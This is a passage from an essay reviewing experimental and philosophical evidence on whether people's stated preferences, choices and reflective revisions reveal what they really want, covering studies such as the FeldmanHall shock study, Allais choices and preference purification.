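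*Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* lists both techniques among the factors that affect the size of the bias, and *External Validity of Contingent Valuation* cites earlier research in which adjusting for certainty narrowed the gap. Murphy and colleagues found that corrections as a group seemed to help in one of their models, but the effect was no longer reliable once they accounted for whether people had answered in a group setting. The result of the certainty correction also depends on the cutoff. If a cutoff of 7 gives 38 per cent instead of 30, the researcher can tell which cutoff is right only by observing real payments, which the survey was meant to make unnecessary.

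Asking people to choose between options instead of naming a price may also help. Murphy and colleagues found less bias with choices, and suggested that seeing alternatives makes people think about what they would give up. For consumer goods, however, Schmidt and Bijmolt found that asking directly for a price was somewhat more accurate than inferring it from choices. *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias in a meta-analysis* (2012) found that experience with the kind of decision also matters. That would help explain why people's answers about groceries are closer to their real choices than their answers about rivers.

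### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The amount people say they would pay should at least depend on how much good the money would do, even when nobody can check that amount against a real payment. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers in Atlanta what their households would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. Different groups read different figures for how many birds the nets would save.

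| Birds saved | Average payment | Payment per bird |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.04 cents |

On average, people said they would pay only a tenth more to save a hundred times as many birds, a pattern called scope insensitivity. To explain such results, Daniel Kahneman and others suggested that people picture one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and name a sum that matches how the picture makes them feel. On this view, people are paying for the satisfaction of helping, which is about the same for any number of birds.

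A utility function doesn't have to give every bird the same value. Someone might care mainly that the species survives, or care less about each extra bird as the number rises. Either could explain payments that rise slowly, but it would be a strange coincidence if nearly all the value came from the first 2,000 birds.

Defenders of surveys blamed this particular questionnaire. It also told people what share of the bird population was at risk: "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%". Anyone who noticed the percentages could reasonably have thought the three problems almost equally small. The researchers had also stopped people in shopping centres, where they may have answered in a hurry. The research was paid for by the oil company Exxon, which was facing claims for environmental damage after a huge spill in Alaska. In 1997 the economist Richard Carson counted 35 studies that had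 tested for scope insensitivity, and in 31 of them people would pay reliably more for a larger amount of what was offered.

Carson's count shows that people usually notice the amount, but not that they respond to it enough, since a study in which people paid 10 per cent more for ten times as many birds would qualify as a success if the sample was large. A good questionnaire can probably show whether people prefer the bigger programme. I would trust it much less as a measure of how much each bird is worth to them, because irrelevant numbers can affect the answer, just as people's social security numbers could affect what they would pay for chocolate.

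### Money against another person's pain

Questions without real stakes usually also give few details about the situation, but one experiment separated the two. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people in Cambridge £20 each and told them that another volunteer was about to receive twenty painful electric shocks. Participants could spend up to £1 on each shock to weaken it, and the full £1 cancelled it. At the end, they could keep whatever was left, multiplied by a random number of up to ten. They met the other volunteer, who was really working for the researchers, and felt a mild sample shock. After each decision, they watched a recording of the volunteer's hand that they thought was live video.

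Another 26 people only read a short description of the experiment and said how much they would keep. Their answers averaged £1.53, and 93 per cent said they would keep nothing. The people who faced the real choice kept £12.52 on average, and every one of them kept something. Of 88 other people who heard about the experiment, 74 per cent predicted the opposite, that people would be kinder when the shocks were real.

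FeldmanHall and colleagues then tried three more imaginary versions, each closer to the real one. The first was a longer written description, and the second had people work through all twenty decisions on a computer. In the third, 15 people also met the other volunteer and felt the sample shock, but knew that the money and the shocks were imaginary. The amount people kept rose at each step, and in the third it was almost exactly what people had kept when the money and shocks were real.

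So most of the gap came from the thin description, and the missing stakes explain little of it. The wish to look good doesn't explain it well either, because people in the last version could have been generous with imaginary money and weren't. With groups this small, though, stakes could still make a difference of two or three pounds.

The short description also changed the choice. Readers had to say whether they would spend their £20 to prevent all the shocks or keep the money, while people in the real task could make twenty small compromises. Someone who would never keep £20 if it meant hurting another person may not mind keeping 60p at a time. People who had felt the sample shock also knew it was unpleasant but bearable, so they may have differed from the readers in their beliefs about the pain rather than in how much they cared about it.

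### Trolley dilemmas with real shocks

FeldmanHall's participants were more selfish in real choices than in hypothetical ones, but real choices aren't always worse. Philosophers have long discussed a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn and colleagues (2018) built a version with mice. Students saw two cages wired to a shock machine, one with five mice and the other with one. After 20 seconds, the five mice would receive a very painful shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse.

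Of the 192 students who faced the real cages, 16 per cent let the shock go to the five mice. Among 83 who only read about the cages, 34 per cent said they would. Students had answered ten ordinary trolley-style questions beforehand, and their answers predicted what they said about the imaginary mice, but not reliably what they did with the real ones. However, students who had approved of sacrificing one to save several had fewer doubts about their decision and felt less uncomfortable.

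No mouse received a shock, and many students suspected that none would. Afterwards, they said they had been 55 per cent sure, on average, that nothing would happen. The results were similar without the most sceptical students, and most had felt very uncomfortable, so they can't have treated it purely as a game.

The claim that ordinary dilemmas don't predict behaviour was too strong. Critics pointed out that finding a reliable link in one group but not in another doesn't show a reliable difference between the groups. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this in their reply and agreed that the experiment had been too small to test the difference. Two of the critics, Plunkett and Greene (2019), still endorsed the general conclusion that studying imaginary judgements can't replace studying real decisions.

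Bostyn's group later ran a larger study, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, in which 794 participants decided whether to let two people receive real, painful shocks or to shock a third person instead. This time, answers to hypothetical dilemmas did predict real choices moderately well, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in an article for general readers, *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

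It may be unreasonable to expect a stronger link between people's answers and their real choices. Participants faced the same choice twice, and about a third switched the second time, mostly to share out the pain. A person's first decision didn't predict the second, made minutes later, so a questionnaire from two weeks before is unlikely to do much better. Participants also gave reasons that don't appear in the usual dilemmas. One thought the pair would suffer less because they had each other, and another didn't want to interfere with fate.

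### Ideal and actual partners

People have far more practice at judging possible partners than at redirecting electric shocks, so their stated preferences about partners might be more accurate. *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) asked 10,358 people in 43 countries how much they wanted each of 35 traits in an ideal partner. They then rated a real person, either their current partner or a possible one, on the same traits and said how they felt about that person romantically.

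On the simplest test, people feel more positive about someone whose traits fit their ideals. The standardised effect is 0.37, where 1 would mean that fit predicted feelings perfectly. But nearly everyone wants a kind and honest partner, and people in love tend to describe their partner that way, so their partner would probably match a stranger's ideals quite well too. When Eastwick and colleagues subtracted the average ideal and the average partner, leaving only what was distinctive about each, the effect fell to 0.19. With a stricter correction, it was 0.11.

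Single traits did much worse. On average, a partner who scored one standard deviation higher on a trait received a romantic rating 0.27 standard deviations higher. If stated ideals worked as utility weights, this figure should be much larger for people who say the trait matters a lot to them.

| How much the person says they want the trait | Average effect of the trait on attraction |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation less than average | 0.23 |
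| Average | 0.27 |
| One standard deviation more than average | 0.31 |

So someone who says humour is essential responds to it only slightly more than someone who says it hardly matters. Stated ideals predicted attraction best for religiousness, where the change per step was 0.13 instead of 0.04, and better than average for extraversion. People differ in how religious or extraverted they want a partner to be, whereas their tastes vary little on honesty.

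As a group, participants also misjudged what they wanted. Of 35 traits, being a good lover was the most strongly linked with attraction, but it ranked only twelfth in their stated ideals. A pleasant smell also mattered more than people said, while patience and being a good listener mattered less. Both sexes underestimated the importance of attractiveness, women more than men. Women overestimated the importance of earning potential, while men underestimated it.

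Some of this may reflect how people describe a partner they already adore. Participants rated the traits themselves, and someone in love may call their partner a good lover because they are in love. The same objection applies to the result for looks. Nisbett and Wilson's students also let a general feeling affect their judgment of a trait when they found a teacher's accent irritating because they disliked him.

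People may also adjust their ideals to fit the partner they have. To check, Eastwick and colleagues surveyed a separate group twice, about three and a half months apart. Around 190 people who were single at first had found a partner by the second survey. The ideals they had stated while single predicted their feelings about the new partner with an effect of 0.24, the same as for people in established relationships. The effect was close to zero among those who stayed single, although it was 0.19 among single people in the international sample. The evidence is therefore strongest for people who have formed a relationship.

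People's partners are an even poorer guide to what they want, because the partner also has to agree. *Contrasting Computational Models of Mate Preference Integration Across 45 Countries* found that people whom others consider more desirable set higher standards and come closer to meeting them. Someone who inferred people's ideals from their partners would conclude that less desirable people want less.

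### Measuring lies

Anna may have known that she wouldn't pay for lower emissions and said she would to look good. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Researchers can't detect it in a single answer, but they can estimate how common it is by asking questions in a way that prevents anyone from knowing what a particular person has admitted.

In the list method, each person in one group reads several harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and reports only how many are true of them. A second group does the same with a sensitive statement added to the list. If the first group's average is 2.1 and the second's is 2.4, the sensitive statement is presumably true of about 30 per cent of people. If only 20 per cent admit it when asked directly, about 10 per cent of people are hiding it.

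A coin toss can give the same protection. Each person tosses a coin in private, says yes if it lands heads, and otherwise answers truthfully. If π is the true share of people with the sensitive trait, then

share who say yes = 0.5 + 0.5π

so if 60 per cent say yes, π is 20 per cent.

In a study published in 2017, Katherine Coffman, Lucas Coffman and Keith Marzilli Ericson used the list method with about 2,500 Americans online. When people were asked directly, 11 per cent said they were not heterosexual, but the figure was 19 per cent with the list method. The list method also showed that more people disapproved of having an openly gay manager. Some people evidently wanted to look good even though they answered the direct questions anonymously on a computer.

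This protection makes the estimates much less precise. With 500 people in each group, and counts that typically differ from the average by about one, chance alone could move the 30 per cent estimate by 12 points either way. Researchers also tend to assume that more admissions mean more honesty. Marc Höglinger and Ben Jann tested this assumption for coin-toss methods, using a dice game in which they could check who had cheated. None of the methods did better overall than asking directly, and one made some honest players look like cheats. Careless answers could similarly inflate list estimates.

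All these methods can reveal only what people already know about themselves. If Anna believes that she would pay the £500, she will say so with or without a coin.

### Self-deception as a way to deceive others

Self-deception is puzzling because someone with false beliefs about their own wants will make worse plans. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, propose that it evolved because it helps people deceive others. Liars may give themselves away by looking nervous or hesitating, but people who believe what they are saying have nothing to hide. They add that self-deception spares people the mental effort of keeping a lie consistent with the truth, and that people forgive an honest mistake more readily than a lie.

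In their theory, people can deceive themselves by looking for welcome information, stopping when they like what they have found, and forgetting what they don't like, so no part of the mind has to know the truth and hide it from another. If Anna reads three articles about how much she could do for the climate and none about car prices, she may sincerely overestimate how much she would pay.

The theory predicts that people will deceive themselves more when they have something to gain from persuading others, and that this self-deception will make them more persuasive. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested both predictions in 2019 in two experiments with 688 people, and the results supported them. After a difficult test, half the participants learned that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Those participants privately became more overconfident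 than the rest before they had spoken to anyone. The researchers also raised some people's confidence with partly random feedback, and these people were then more persuasive.

Later, the same two researchers and Egon Tripodi studied debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign each team a side to argue. Debaters came to believe more strongly in their assigned side. That fits the theory, but thinking of arguments for one side while preparing might sway people even without any mechanism for deceiving others.

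A common objection to the theory that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better is that lying is already easy. In a review of many experiments, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people told lies from truths correctly 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. If hardly anyone can spot a lie, believing it yourself brings little benefit. Von Hippel and Trivers reply that most such experiments involve strangers who lie about unimportant things and can't be questioned, whereas our ancestors had to lie to people who knew them well and could ask around. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory depend on how well people detect lies in conditions that are much harder to study.

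People may also deceive themselves because it feels good or keeps them motivated, as Quilty-Dunn said of rationalisation. Comfort alone can't explain the experiment with the test, because the chance to earn money from persuasion changed what people believed. But the experiment shows only that people today respond to such incentives. They could have learned this response, since a child who believes his own excuses may get away with more. There is fairly good evidence that self-deception helps people persuade, but the claim that it evolved for that purpose is still a guess.

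When the tendency operates matters more for Anna's answer than where it comes from. If the theory is right, people should describe themselves least accurately on subjects where they most want others to think well of them, such as generosity and loyalty. They should be more accurate on subjects like the size of a kitchen, which may be one reason people did so well in the studies of rental homes.

### When the choice misleads

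This section has so far judged people's answers against their real choices, but some cases from social media cast doubt on that standard. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users in early 2023. Twitter's algorithm picked posts that it predicted people would click on, like, reply to or share, so it relied on a kind of revealed preference. The researchers compared the posts it chose for each user with those the user would have seen in chronological order, and asked users about both.

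Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62 per cent expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of those in the chronological feed. The algorithm's political posts also made users feel worse about people on the other political side. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its choice of political posts. When the researchers re-ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see, the posts were less angry and hostile, though users might also have seen fewer posts from people they disagreed with.

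Users who said they didn't want angry posts may have been flattering themselves, for the reasons in this section. But a click is also weak evidence of a preference. It takes a fraction of a second and shows that something caught a person's attention. People slow down to look at a car crash without wanting more crashes. They can also want something without liking it, as Berridge's rats did. And the algorithm learned from the behaviour of millions of users, so a post in Ben's feed may reflect what other people clicked on.

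A choice can mislead even when the person has thought carefully about it. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, offered American college students money to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They also asked what the students would pay, or would need to be paid, for other students at their university to deactivate along with them. In the 2023 version of the paper, the average TikTok user valued the possibilities like this:

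| | Value compared with the present |
|---|---|
| Everyone keeps using TikTok | $0 |
| Only the user leaves | −$59 |
| Everyone leaves, including the user | +$28 |

For Instagram, the last two figures were −$47 and +$10. The average TikTok user would have to be paid $59 a month to leave while others stayed, but would pay to be rid of the app if everyone else had to leave too. The price of leaving alone is therefore a misleading measure of what TikTok is worth to its users. People stay in large part because they fear missing out on what their friends are doing there, and that fear would go if their friends left.

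The researchers attached real consequences to both kinds of choice, so the students weren't saying one thing and doing another, and their choices were consistent. A student who stays on TikTok shows a preference for staying over being the only one who leaves. That doesn't show whether the student would prefer a world without TikTok, because no student can choose that alone. The exact sums are uncertain, since some students may have doubted that the researchers could get everyone else to leave, and four weeks without an app is different from losing it for good. But the researchers had to ask, because no record of ordinary use, however long, could have shown that these users would rather be without the platform.

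## What reflection does to preferences

People's choices and what they say they want can both mislead about what they actually want. One remedy is to let people think things over and treat what they want afterwards as their real preference. This works only if reflection reveals a preference they already had.

Some people, asked whether it is ever all right to kill, will firmly say no, then add an exception when someone mentions self-defence. The commenter who sketched the layered account thinks their preferences stayed the same throughout, and that the mention of self-defence prompted them to replace a ready-made answer with a more accurate one. If reflection always works like this, it brings people's words and shortcuts into line with their underlying weights, and only stated preferences can be inconsistent.

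To support this, the commenter imagines someone who would rather have ice cream than go without, would rather everyone had it than just themselves, and would rather nobody had it than everyone. The commenter is right that such a person has no best outcome to aim for. This means that no utility function can describe these preferences, but someone could still have them.

The argument also covers only transitivity. The commenter's main opponent accepts transitivity but sees good reasons to reject the other three axioms, and reports preferences that break at least independence and continuity. The opponent still endorses these preferences after years of argument. The commenter expected any example to be only apparently inconsistent. The opponent asked whether the commenter would accept a truly inconsistent example as a counterexample or say that it needed more reflection. The commenter couldn't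 say without seeing the example.

If any failure can be blamed on too little reflection, no evidence can disprove the claim. To test it, researchers would have to decide in advance how long people will reflect and which arguments they will hear. If the claim is true, inconsistencies should become rarer, and people should settle on the same choices whichever argument they hear first. When two of Anna's choices conflict, the weights fitted to her other choices should also predict which of the two she will take back.

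### Letting a rule choose

*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they wanted their choices to obey six axioms. Coloured circles stood for lotteries that could pay up to $30. For transitivity, the offer was roughly this: if you choose blue over orange and orange over green, we will choose blue over green for you. Participants could accept the rule or make the choice themselves, and either decision could affect their pay. The study also offered the reverse of each rule (here, choosing green over blue) to check that people weren't just accepting everything.

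People accepted the axioms about 85 per cent of the time and the reversed rules about 10 per cent. They then made 33 choices between lotteries that the researchers had picked to tempt them to break the axioms. Accepting an axiom did not help people follow it. Those who had accepted one broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

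Finally, participants saw each rule they had accepted next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Kept both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an option you didn't pick shouldn't change your pick | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
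| Choose the same way each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Changing a part that two lotteries share shouldn't matter (branch independence) | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the lottery with better chances at every level of prize (dominance) | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck count a choice as a mistake if the person changes it to fit an axiom they still want to follow. Nearly half of the violations were mistakes by that standard, while people gave up the axiom in only 13 per cent of cases. In a later online version, one participant who had switched all their inconsistent choices to fit the axiom said those choices had been the hardest to make.

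More than a third of the conflicts remained. Some people may have been tired of revising. People left 31 per cent of conflicts alone at the first opportunity and 40 per cent at the last, which could be chance, but when turning down a rule cost $1, the share rose from 33 to 65 per cent. Others may not have understood the conflict. People usually failed to bring their choices into line with dominance, even though it was the most popular axiom.

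The results for independence, the axiom that the Allais choices test, are much weaker than the totals suggest. In the online version, 500 people considered independence and its reverse. When their choices conflicted with independence, they changed the choices 31 per cent of the time and gave up the rule 24 per cent of the time. For the reversed rule, which makes no sense, the figures were 31 and 22 per cent. People who did poorly on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to give it up, while those who did well were about equally likely to do either. If changing choices to fit independence were a sign of clearer thinking, the people who did well on the test should have done it more.

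Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data one axiom at a time. For two axioms, transitivity and the rule about removing options, they found reliable evidence that people were more willing to change their choices to follow the axiom than to follow its reverse. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for removing options, though the effects were smaller. They found no such evidence for the other four axioms, but this doesn't show that people reject them. For example, there were only seven conflicts with the reverse of "choose the same way each time", too few for a useful comparison. Bayle and colleagues suspect that people often don't recognise violations of the more complicated axioms, even when someone points them out.

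### Breaking a rule on purpose

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, addressed the criticism that this design made the axioms look too attractive, since almost any rule seems sensible next to its reverse. They left out the reversed rules, called each axiom a "choice assistant" instead of a rule, and let people review all their choices about an axiom together, including those that had obeyed it. On average, 61 per cent of their 237 participants in Bonn accepted a given axiom. Acceptance ranged from 83 per cent for dominance to 40 per cent for branch independence.

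The researchers also picked lotteries that gave people a reason to break the axioms. In this one, the computer draws a number from 1 to 100, and the columns show the chance of each pair of prizes:

| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20 per cent chance of €30, but the chance of winning at least €9 is 62 per cent in the first and 58 per cent in the second. The first therefore dominates the second. But someone who chooses the first has a 20 per cent chance of getting nothing and seeing that the second would have paid €30. A person who hates that kind of regret could sensibly choose the second. In an earlier experiment, with prizes a third as large and in pounds, 42 per cent of people chose it.

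Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person later corrected it and ended up wanting to follow the axiom. They called it intentional if the person kept violating the axiom and ended up not wanting to follow it. About a quarter of the 948 combinations of person and axiom fell clearly into one of these groups, and roughly 70 per cent of those were intentional. Mistakes and intentional violations were about equally common for dominance, but intentional violations were more common for the other three axioms.

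| | Share of all participants | Share of those who could be classified |
|---|---|---|
| Never broke an axiom | 11% | 24% |
| Broke axioms only by mistake | 11% | 24% |
| Broke axioms only on purpose | 23% | 52% |
| Mixed or unclear | 55% | |

So the finding that 52 per cent of people reject at least one axiom applies to fewer than half the participants.

The disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck depends a good deal on which participants are counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had accepted an axiom and then violated it. When Herweg and colleagues likewise left out people who hadn't initially accepted the axiom, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom, to 13 per cent for dominance and 43 per cent for transitivity. Displaying the lotteries more plainly made little difference, except that nobody violated dominance any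 more.

Leaving out the people who turned down the assistant biases the result towards mistakes, since they are the most likely to reject the axiom. But including them is also a problem, because someone can turn down an assistant without rejecting its advice. Ben may think transitivity is sensible and still prefer to choose for himself. If he then doesn't bother to revise his choices, he is counted as breaking it on purpose. The most convincing rejections come from people who first accepted an axiom, saw that their choices broke it, and then dropped the axiom. There were 49 of these among the 167 intentional violations, compared with 73 mistakes in all.

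### Which argument people hear

People have disagreed about the Allais choices from the start. When Allais put them to the statistician Leonard Savage at a conference in Paris in 1952, Savage's answers violated the independence condition of his own theory. On reflection, Savage changed one answer and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original answers were reasonable.

Humphrey and Kruse tested both positions on 147 people, who could win real money. Each person made a pair of Allais choices. Those who had broken independence then read Savage's argument for obeying it, while those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. Then everyone chose again.

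Savage's argument persuaded 32 of the 60 people who read it to stop breaking independence, while 33 of the 87 who read the other argument started breaking it. The overall rate of violations therefore stayed at about 41 per cent. At first the violations went about equally in both directions, but afterwards 50 people showed the pattern Allais defended and only 11 showed the opposite one. Psychologists had found in 1974 that people still break independence after reading such arguments, but their study had only 29 participants and used imaginary money.

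People moved in whichever direction the argument pointed, which is some evidence against the claim that reflection brings out fixed weights. Some may have been going along with the experimenter, although more people would then probably have switched. The commenter could also say that nobody had reflected enough, since each person read only one side. A fairer test would give everyone both arguments in random order. If those who read Savage last agreed with him more often than those who read him first, the order would partly explain their preferences.

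The best evidence for the commenter comes from *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020). The researchers gave 596 Cornell students imaginary choices about investing for retirement, and often presented the same choice in two ways. For example, one version might describe a gamble in stages, and the other might give only the final chances. When a student's answers differed, the researchers showed both and asked whether it made sense to answer the same way or differently. Students could then change either answer, both or neither. The researchers invited 275 of the students back two to four weeks later, and 237 returned and repeated the exercise.

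| | First answers | End of second session |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistencies, as a share of those possible | 22.4% | 8.4% |
| Intransitive choices, as a share of those possible | 38.1% | 5.3% |

To check whether students would change anything they were asked about, the researchers also included pairs of answers that were already consistent. Students changed those only 1.9 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for inconsistent pairs. So they weren't revising at random, but the question may have led them to think that a sensible person would give consistent answers.

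Benjamin and colleagues also estimated how much the students disliked risk. By the end, random error in their choices had fallen by about 70 per cent, with no sign of a systematic change in their average dislike of risk. The commenter would predict this if reflection removes noise without changing the weights. But the estimates of risk aversion were imprecise, and individual students could have become bolder or more cautious without changing the average. The researchers also assumed that real preferences satisfy expected utility, which is part of what the commenter needs to show.

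One kind of inconsistency did not become rarer. It violates the axiom that a choice shouldn't depend on what might have happened but didn't. Regret does depend on what might have happened, so the students may have had a reason to reject the axiom.

### Three ways to choose badly

Changing a choice after thinking doesn't prove that the original was wrong. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard, under which a choice is improvable if someone with the same information and aims, but a perfect ability to work out the best option, would have chosen differently. By this standard, a shortcut that sensibly saves effort can still lead to an improvable choice.

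In their framework, a person has a set of options X. Each option x leads to consequences with certain probabilities, F, and a function u expresses what the person really cares about. The best choice is the x in X with the highest value of u(F(x)). There are three ways to miss it:

- Characterisation failure means getting X or F wrong. Anna overlooks a third car on the forecourt, or misreads the brochure and thinks the estate uses little petrol.
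- Optimisation failure means understanding the options but not finding the best one. Anna knows all the figures but compares only two of the cars to save time.
- Judgement failure means using the wrong aims, some function v in place of u. Anna gives looks more weight than they really have for her.

Researchers can check characterisation by asking people what they think their options are and what each would lead to. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove a judgement failure. Take the claim that people drink too many sugary drinks because they put too little weight on health. One could show that they didn't think about their health, underestimated the risks, or didn't realise how much illness would affect their lives. All of these are failures to understand the consequences. If someone understands them fully and still thinks the drinks are worth it, there are no further facts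 to show that person.

This means that nobody can prove a person's weights mistaken, which the commenter might welcome. But the weights may still change, or may never have been definite.

Optimisation failures are also hard to detect. In the main experiment, 999 people chose between a sure sum and a chance of $30, such as $23 or $25 for certain against an 80 per cent chance of $30. Someone who cared only about the average payment would have taken the safe option half the time. A subset of people had to write down the chances and prizes just before choosing, and they took the safe option 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers cut all the chances to a fifth, people picked the safer option 15 percentage points less often, although under independence the cut shouldn't change their choices.

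These people filled in 11 per cent of the tables incorrectly, but both patterns were at least as strong when the tables were right. Simple misunderstanding therefore doesn't explain the patterns. But a correct table doesn't rule out other errors. In similar questions without any risk, where the right answer was just the larger sum of money, many people with correct tables still picked the smaller one.

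Asking people how confident they felt was no better. They often reported low confidence because a gamble might turn out badly, or because they liked both options about equally. Neither reason means they could have chosen better. So it is still unclear whether people who avoid small risks are making a mistake or just don't like risk.

### Wanting to want something

Philosophers have suggested other ways to decide which of a person's wants are really theirs. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. He described an addict who craves a drug but doesn't want that craving to determine what he does. When he takes the drug anyway, he is acting on a desire he doesn't identify with. Another addict with the same craving may be happy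 to have it. Both make the same choice, but only the first is acting against his own will.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are just more desires, and asked why they should count as what the whole person wants. If each needs backing from a higher-order desire, the series never ends. Frankfurt answered that a person can identify with a desire decisively, so that no further question arises. That ends the series, but a person can identify decisively with the wrong desire. A gay teenager in a hostile town might wish with all his heart that he weren't attracted to other boys. Ten years later, he is probably still attracted to men but no longer wishes he weren't. If Byrnes is right that people judge their desires by how they would look to those they admire, such changes should be common, because people come to admire different people.

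In reflective equilibrium, a person compares general principles with judgements about particular cases and, when they conflict, revises either one until they agree. Nelson Goodman described the method in 1955 for rules of reasoning, and John Rawls named it and applied it to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people to take one step of this kind on their final screen, with an axiom as the principle and lottery choices as the judgements.

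The commenter also uses the term "reflective equilibrium" and expects the process to end, in practice, in a single consistent set of preferences. The method doesn't guarantee this. Savage kept the independence axiom and changed a choice, but someone else could reach equilibrium just as well by keeping both Allais choices and dropping the axiom. The commenter's opponent seems to have done something like this. A person's principles and judgements can therefore agree, which is consistency in the philosopher's sense, and still violate an axiom that a utility function needs.

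### What an informed self would want

On another view, what is good for a person is what they would want if they knew enough. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly thinks through all the relevant facts. This might remove a fear of dogs that began with one bad-tempered terrier, or a hunger for money that comes from a poor childhood. But thinking about facts can also change desires in ways that have nothing to do with a person's good. Vividly picturing digestion might put Anna off dinner with friends, but that wouldn't show the dinners are bad for her.

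Peter Railton's version, from 1986, asks what an informed self would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Treating the informed self as an adviser matters because an informed person's own wants can be useless to someone who knows less. For example, a fully informed Lonnie would not need a doctor himself, but would still want the real Lonnie to see one.

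Benjamin and colleagues cite Railton among the philosophers behind their procedure. They admit that their students were nowhere near fully informed, and assume that becoming better informed brings people closer to what they would want with full information. This assumption can fail, because someone who learns only the risks of an operation may turn it down when they would accept it if they also knew its benefits. Repeated rounds of revision in the experiment produced no such reversals, but the choices were simple.

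David Sobel argued in 1994 that the fully informed adviser may be impossible. To compare the lives Anna could lead, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. Some lives feel the way they do partly because the people living them know nothing else. A woman who has always lived in a strict religious community doesn't experience it as one option among many, and an adviser who remembers a dozen other lives can't experience it the way that woman does. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next, but she would still have to remember them all at the end to compare them, and there may be no single point of view from which she can do so fairly.

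Connie Rosati raised a different problem in 1995. Gaining so much knowledge and experience would change Anna's personality, and the adviser might then have concerns she doesn't share. Anna could reasonably ask why that person's wishes should settle what is good for her. A defender can reply that we take advice from doctors who are nothing like us, but a doctor tells patients how to get what they already want, such as less pain, while the informed self is supposed to decide what is worth wanting.

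These objections matter less when the missing facts are few and the aim is clear. Lonnie needs one fact about milk, and learning it wouldn't make him a different person. They matter much more for choices like whether to have children, where the experience may change what a person cares about.

### The inner rational agent

Many economists hope to avoid these difficulties by correcting only obvious errors. They take a person's inconsistent choices, remove the effects of inattention, poor information and weak self-control, and treat what is left as the true preference. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. On this view, psychology explains only the mistakes, and the inner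 agent's consistent preferences need no explanation.

They accept that purification sometimes works. Someone who buys the same electricity from the more expensive of two suppliers has almost certainly made a mistake. But in one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while others valued the chance to get the same mug at $3.12. In another, workers choosing a snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. It is easy to agree that ownership and the time of day shouldn't matter so much, but that doesn't tell us whether the mug is worth $7.12 or $3.12, or whether the healthy snack is better than the unhealthy one.

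Infante and colleagues illustrate the problem with Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much Joe would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit would be. But unless something about Joe already determines how much health a given amount of enjoyment is worth, SuperReasoner can't work out which to choose. He too might take whichever is at the front, without making an error.

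In terms of the layered account, purification assumes that the weights exist and that the shortcuts merely hide them. Muehlhauser made a similar assumption when he hoped to find a hidden utility function by removing the effects of habit. If the weights are only partly fixed, removing every mistake still leaves some choices open. Partly fixed weights would fit the evidence that people's rankings are fairly stable but their exact weights depend on the question.

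The criticism is too broad for some of its targets. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged in *On the Econ within*, their reply to Hausman, that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they were attacking. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing how well a person reasons from how well their attitudes fit together. Economists could then aim for preferences that fit together without assuming that a flawless reasoner inside the person produced them. But many sets of preferences fit together; a student could consistently value the mug at either $7.12 or $3.12, regardless of who owned it.

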